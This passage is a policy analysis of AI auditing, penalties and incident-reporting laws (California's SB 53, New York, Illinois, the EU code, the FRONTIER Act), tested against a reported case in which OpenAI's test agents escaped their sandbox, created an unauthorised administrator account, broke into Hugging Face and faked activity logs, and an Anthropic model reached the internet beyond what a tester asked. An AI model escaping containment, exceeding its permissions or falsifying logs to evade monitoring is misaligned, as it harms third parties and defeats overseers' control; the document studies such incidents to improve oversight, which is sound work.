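Some security precautions make the checking worse. If auditors can't take notes, they may forget details, and nobody can later verify what they saw. A company could also cite security to keep auditors away from something it wants to hide. The July bill required any restrictions on verification organisations to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and any serious limit on access had to appear in the report. It set no such limits on restrictions for the yearly audit, so developers would have more room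 to obstruct it. A better rule would keep the auditors' notes in a locked room at the company and give the regulator a key.

### Penalties that change a company's choices

Inspections do little good if a company can afford to ignore what they find. Suppose a developer saves $20 million a year by skipping a control, and an inspector has a 25% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $80 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below that, unless a court counts many violations.

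The July version of the FRONTIER Act set the same maximum of $1 million but specified that each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that skipped the control for a year could owe $365 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $91 million, well above the saving from skipping the control.

Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that rise with the seriousness of the failure. Gaps in paperwork might cost $100,000 to $500,000, while repeated failure to install core controls could cost up to $10 million. Fines for systemic failure or wilful negligence would start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day it continued. They would cap the total at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%.

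A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days of daily fines, and would then face no further fines for delay. A start-up with a dangerous model and no revenue would have a cap of zero. Basing the cap on the larger of revenue and spending would fix the problem for start-ups, but deterring further delay once a developer reaches its cap requires a non-financial penalty.

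Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A badly protected server probably wouldn't meet that requirement, even if it held the weights of a very dangerous model.

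Suspending a model's use doesn't protect its weights either, because they remain on the same servers. After a security failure, it would make more sense to bar the company from training anything more capable until it had fixed the problem, and to make it move or disconnect the exposed copies immediately. Mitch and colleagues propose such a training halt for repeated or severe violations. A long halt could cost a leading developer far more than any fine, so regulators may hesitate to order one. They would need smaller steps to use first, and a record of using them.

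Losing federal contracts is a milder threat, and its force depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from them. A developer that earned 2% of its revenue from the government would directly lose at most that 2%, though private customers might also take the loss of approval as a warning.

Audits might help victims of a breach who sue, because a company that had read about a weakness in an auditor's report and not fixed it would find it harder to call the theft unforeseeable. For the same reason, the company's lawyers may prefer auditors who write vague reports. By contrast, the July bill gave verification organisations immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might take on the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with it, the main penalty for a careless verifier would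 be losing its licence, and the government might be slow to revoke licences if only a few firms had one.

For now, most enforcement begins after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the state has since sued OpenAI. A state investigation can cover conduct that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, including what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from the company, with little success. If a law had given a regulator routine access to alert records, the regulator could have asked about the agents in June, while there was still time to stop the test.

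## Incident reporting and the missing public record

A regulator without staff inside a developer usually has to rely on the company to report when something has gone wrong. A law can require such reports, but whether anyone learns anything from them depends on how it defines which events a company must report, when the reporting period begins, how long it lasts, who receives the report and what the public eventually sees.

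When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an engineer finds signs of a theft on Monday and the security team confirms it on Friday. If a 72-hour deadline starts at the first reasonable suspicion, the report is due on Thursday. If it starts at confirmation, the company has until the following Monday, and it can gain more time by investigating slowly.

The table compares the three state laws, the EU's rules and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that has since been revised.

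| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 | Not law |
| Theft of weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as California | Same as California | If it leads to serious harm or a serious breach | Yes |
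| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it confirms the incident or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it learns that its model was involved | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office | Commerce Department |
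| Summary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None required | Yearly from 2028 |

All four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report then goes to the police or another suitable authority.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice depend on the harm. A developer that has signed the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, perhaps because a breach may still be going on. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

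### Theft without injury, and escapes during tests

SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy copied the weights of a company's best model and the company found out the next day, California wouldn't require a report. If the spy's employer used the model two years later in an attack that killed hospital patients, the duty to report would begin when the developer discovered the connection, which it might never do.

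Lawmakers seem to have chosen this limit deliberately. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that lawmakers made to address opposition. One restricted some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The law defines the same term more broadly in its section on whistleblowers. That definition also counts the theft of weights if it causes damage to or loss of property, and it covers less advanced models. But it only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't add to what the company must report.

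California requires reports of three other kinds of event. The first is harm on the law's catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The third, and the only one that doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

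It is also the only one with an exception for tests. The California Legislature's text excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so the exception wouldn't apply if a model injured someone during a test. Press accounts have described it too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

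The exception makes sense for cases like one from April, described by KQED, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Reporting that a model had done what a tester asked would be pointless. But Mythos went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. A law could sensibly exempt the escape the researcher requested and still cover the unrequested internet access.

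None of the American texts lists the theft of research secrets as a reportable event. They also don't list poisoned training data, unless the poisoning leads to one of the listed harms. A developer that lost its best training methods to a rival country would not have to report the theft in any of the three states, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't change that.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

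The next table applies each definition to the attack on Hugging Face, assuming that all the rules were in force and that the Commission could already enforce its own.

| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, because the definition is the same | None |
| Illinois's act | Probably not, for the same reason | None |
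| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious breach involving its model | July 25 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Between May 29 and July 22 |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His conclusion is understandable because nobody was hurt, the agents aren't known to have taken any weights, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

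The deception category is the best argument on the other side. Mission Local reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests may not apply. California would still have to show that the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court could disagree with Snow, but a company's lawyers could also defend a decision not to report without much difficulty.

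In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the rules don't cover an internal prototype. But OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so this argument would fail if that model was already on the European market. OpenAI's five days to report would have started on July 20, when it linked its agents to the attack.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, but hundreds of agents breaking into another company is a clear example. It is harder to say when OpenAI knew enough for the reporting period to begin, and the table shows how much the deadline depends on the answer. The 15-day column uses California's deadline, as if the state's definition had covered the attack.

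| What OpenAI knew | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were online when they shouldn't have been (about May 26) | May 29 | June 10 |
| Agents were using the package store to reach the rest of the network (June 27) | June 30 | July 12 |
| Someone had created an unauthorised administrator account (July 5) | July 8 | July 20 |
| Agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems (July 19) | July 22 | August 3 |

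A 72-hour rule would have required a report on the June 27 findings by June 30, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, while a 15-day rule would have allowed the developer to wait until July 12.

A report wouldn't have stopped the test by itself. Someone at the Commerce Department would have had to read it, understand it and call OpenAI, and the bill lets the department suspend a model only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. But a legal deadline of three days to decide whether to notify the government could also have helped inside OpenAI, because the on-call staff's findings would probably have reached a lawyer or senior manager.

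### The dispute over California's threshold

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant "to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable up to a point, since a state emergency office doesn't need a report each time an employee of an AI company clicks on a malicious link.

But the attack on Hugging Face was nothing like that, and the legislature described a broader purpose in its findings, which call timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A definition that mostly requires deaths or injuries can't serve that purpose well, because by then the risk has already emerged. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's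 thresholds for an incident report when it passed.

OpenAI asked California on August 21 to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. The company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

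This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means that an incident would be reportable before it did any damage. But the definition is narrow and closely fits the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI. It wouldn't cover a spy stealing OpenAI's weights, because OpenAI would be the victim. It probably wouldn't cover the agents that filled a German wiki with messages either, since the wiki was public and no confidential information seems to have been at risk.

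OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for its request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who thinks smaller competitors may find it harder than OpenAI to absorb the costs of new safeguards. This objection applies mainly to the monitoring and security measures, which OpenAI describes as costly. Filing a report takes a few hours, so California could widen the duty to report without adding much work for any developer.

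Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but didn't think the work was finished. In October, state lawmakers questioned company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify*, the November report by Ziosi and colleagues, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

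### Confidential reports and yearly totals

With a broader definition, the government would learn more, but the public might still learn nothing. Developers submit their reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers have no right to see them. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

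From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If no event in 2026 meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and so no developer files a report, the first summary could truthfully list none for that year, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

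Even the confidential reports may contain little. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, say how long the problem went unnoticed, or describe any fix. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

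The other states use similar forms and also keep the reports secret. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a report remains exempt from public disclosure even after the office passes it to another agency. The summaries from New York and Illinois will at least include recommended changes to the law and other relevant developments. The FRONTIER Act's summary would go to Congress and the president and would be anonymized in the same way.

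Anonymous totals work better for thousands of hospitals than for a handful of AI developers. Suppose a summary lists two incidents last year, both involving internal models. The public can't tell whether one company had both, whether the problems were fixed, or whether the news had already covered these incidents. Adding enough detail to make the summary useful would probably also reveal which companies were involved.

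Some of the laws also allow reports to bypass the states. California may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if that rule doesn't send reports to California. Illinois has a similar provision, but New York requires the developer to send it a copy. If the FRONTIER Act became law, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports made to the Commerce Department. Without such access, a state that accepted a federal substitute might know less than it does now.

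SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. An independent start-up with no revenue could ignore the duty without risking a fine under the law. New York's penalties are also limited to large developers, while the FRONTIER Act's would apply to all frontier developers.

According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the California report that preceded SB 53 suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to those for aviation and medicines. California adopted incident reporting but not the public registry.

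### Data breaches, aviation and critical infrastructure

California has shown that a disclosure law can create a public record. In 2002, it passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data, and the law took effect in 2003. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians under the law that criminals had obtained their information. People elsewhere then asked whether they were affected, and the company notified about 110,000 more. Every other state eventually adopted a similar law.

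States adopted data breach disclosure laws in different years, which let researchers compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

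This is better evidence than exists for most security rules, but the effect is small, and complaints are an imperfect measure. A breach notice may prompt people to check their accounts and complain about thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit. Part of the benefit comes from customers who protect themselves after a notice, for example by freezing their credit. People have no similar way to protect themselves when a thief copies a model, so a public reporting duty for AI developers would have to work mainly by making companies more careful and helping others learn from their mistakes.

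Aviation has the best-known system for learning from mistakes before they kill anyone. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

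The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send voluntary reports of dangerous situations to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, pays for the system but doesn't run it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

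A similar system could collect near misses at AI companies, such as a badly configured sandbox that an engineer might otherwise fix without telling anyone outside the team. But anonymity is harder to preserve when there are only a few developers. Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report. In aviation, operators must report serious accidents to federal investigators, who publish their findings.

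Reporting duties can take years to start. In March 2022, Congress passed a broader cyber law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in important industries to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it, and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

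CIRCIA may cover some frontier developers as large technology companies, depending on the final rule. Reports made under it are also confidential, but CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter. These are much more useful to network defenders than a yearly total, because attackers may have changed their methods by the time the total appears.

### Dangerous details, trivial reports and companies that look away

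If a developer reports an unfixed flaw in the software that protects its weights, anyone who steals the report learns how to get in, so a government database of such reports would be a target. This risk is a good reason to store the reports securely and delay publishing technical details, but it doesn't justify permanently hiding that an incident happened. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems before it knew whose agents were responsible.

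A broad duty could also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over roughly a decade. Frontier AI has few developers, but they run enormous numbers of tests. Suppose a developer runs ten million test tasks a month, an agent tries to leave its environment in one task out of 10,000, and barriers stop 99.5% of those attempts. That would mean 1,000 attempts a month, of which five succeed. A regulator could read reports on those five escapes, and a count would be enough for the other 995 attempts.

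The most serious objection to mandatory reporting is that it gives companies a reason to detect fewer incidents. A developer could switch off a monitor, keep its logs for only a week or tell staff not to put their suspicions in writing. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and there is a 20% chance that outsiders would discover the incident anyway. Hiding it has an expected cost of $2 million, so the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million before reporting became cheaper, whereas California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million.

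Higher fines for concealment would help, but they wouldn't apply to a company that made sure it never learned of an incident. The law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor tests and keep records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants developers to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because early signs are scattered and easily lost. OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring, which is the most useful part of its request.

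### A reporting duty that would produce a record

A better law could define reportable events by what happened to the model or its environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. It could also vary the amount of detail required by how serious the event was.

| Event | Report to the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies, opens or alters model weights without permission | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | A short notice naming the company within 30 days |
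| A model gets into a system it has no permission to use, including during a test | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | A short notice naming the company within 30 days |
| Someone steals important research secrets or tampers with training data | Within 15 days of a reasonable belief | A yearly total, with more detail once it is safe |
| A barrier stops a model's attempt to escape | A count every three months, with the number of tests | Yearly rates |

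The first report could be as short as California's, because nobody knows much after three days. A fuller report would follow within perhaps 60 days and cover the cause, who noticed the problem and when, who had the power to stop it, and what has changed since. The clock should start when any responsible employee learns of the incident, so that a company can't delay reporting by keeping the news from its lawyers.

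The regulator could postpone a public notice while a flaw remained unfixed or police were pursuing a thief. Each postponement should expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless an official renews it and gives reasons to a legislative committee. Otherwise, officials could cite "national security" to withhold notices indefinitely. Some thefts by foreign states would probably stay secret for years anyway, because disclosing them could reveal how the government found out.

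Reports of near misses could go to a separate body that can't impose fines, as in aviation. Reporting a near miss shouldn't protect a company that deliberately broke the law, but it could protect an engineer who made an honest mistake. Victims, suppliers and outside researchers should be able to report as well. California already lets members of the public submit reports, though its officials don't have to review them.

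After a few years, the regulator would have some of the numbers that the public list of known cases can't provide. With counts of tests, it could see whether escapes per million tests were rising as models became more capable. Dates would show where delays occurred. If several companies took weeks to tell anyone with the authority to stop a test, the regulator could set a time limit for that step and later check whether the delays had shrunk.

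Reports from outsiders could also help estimate how many incidents everyone had missed. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year and outsiders independently report ten, six of which are also on the developers' list. The developers have then caught 60% of the incidents the outsiders found. If they catch the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 50. The two lists together contain only 34, so about 16 incidents remain unknown.

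The estimate depends on the two groups finding incidents independently. A noisy attack is easier for both to notice, so the lists would overlap too much and the true total would probably be higher than 50. Incidents that never leave a company's own network would be almost invisible to outsiders, so the method would provide little information about them. For these incidents, inspectors could stage harmless escapes without warning and count how many the company detected and reported.
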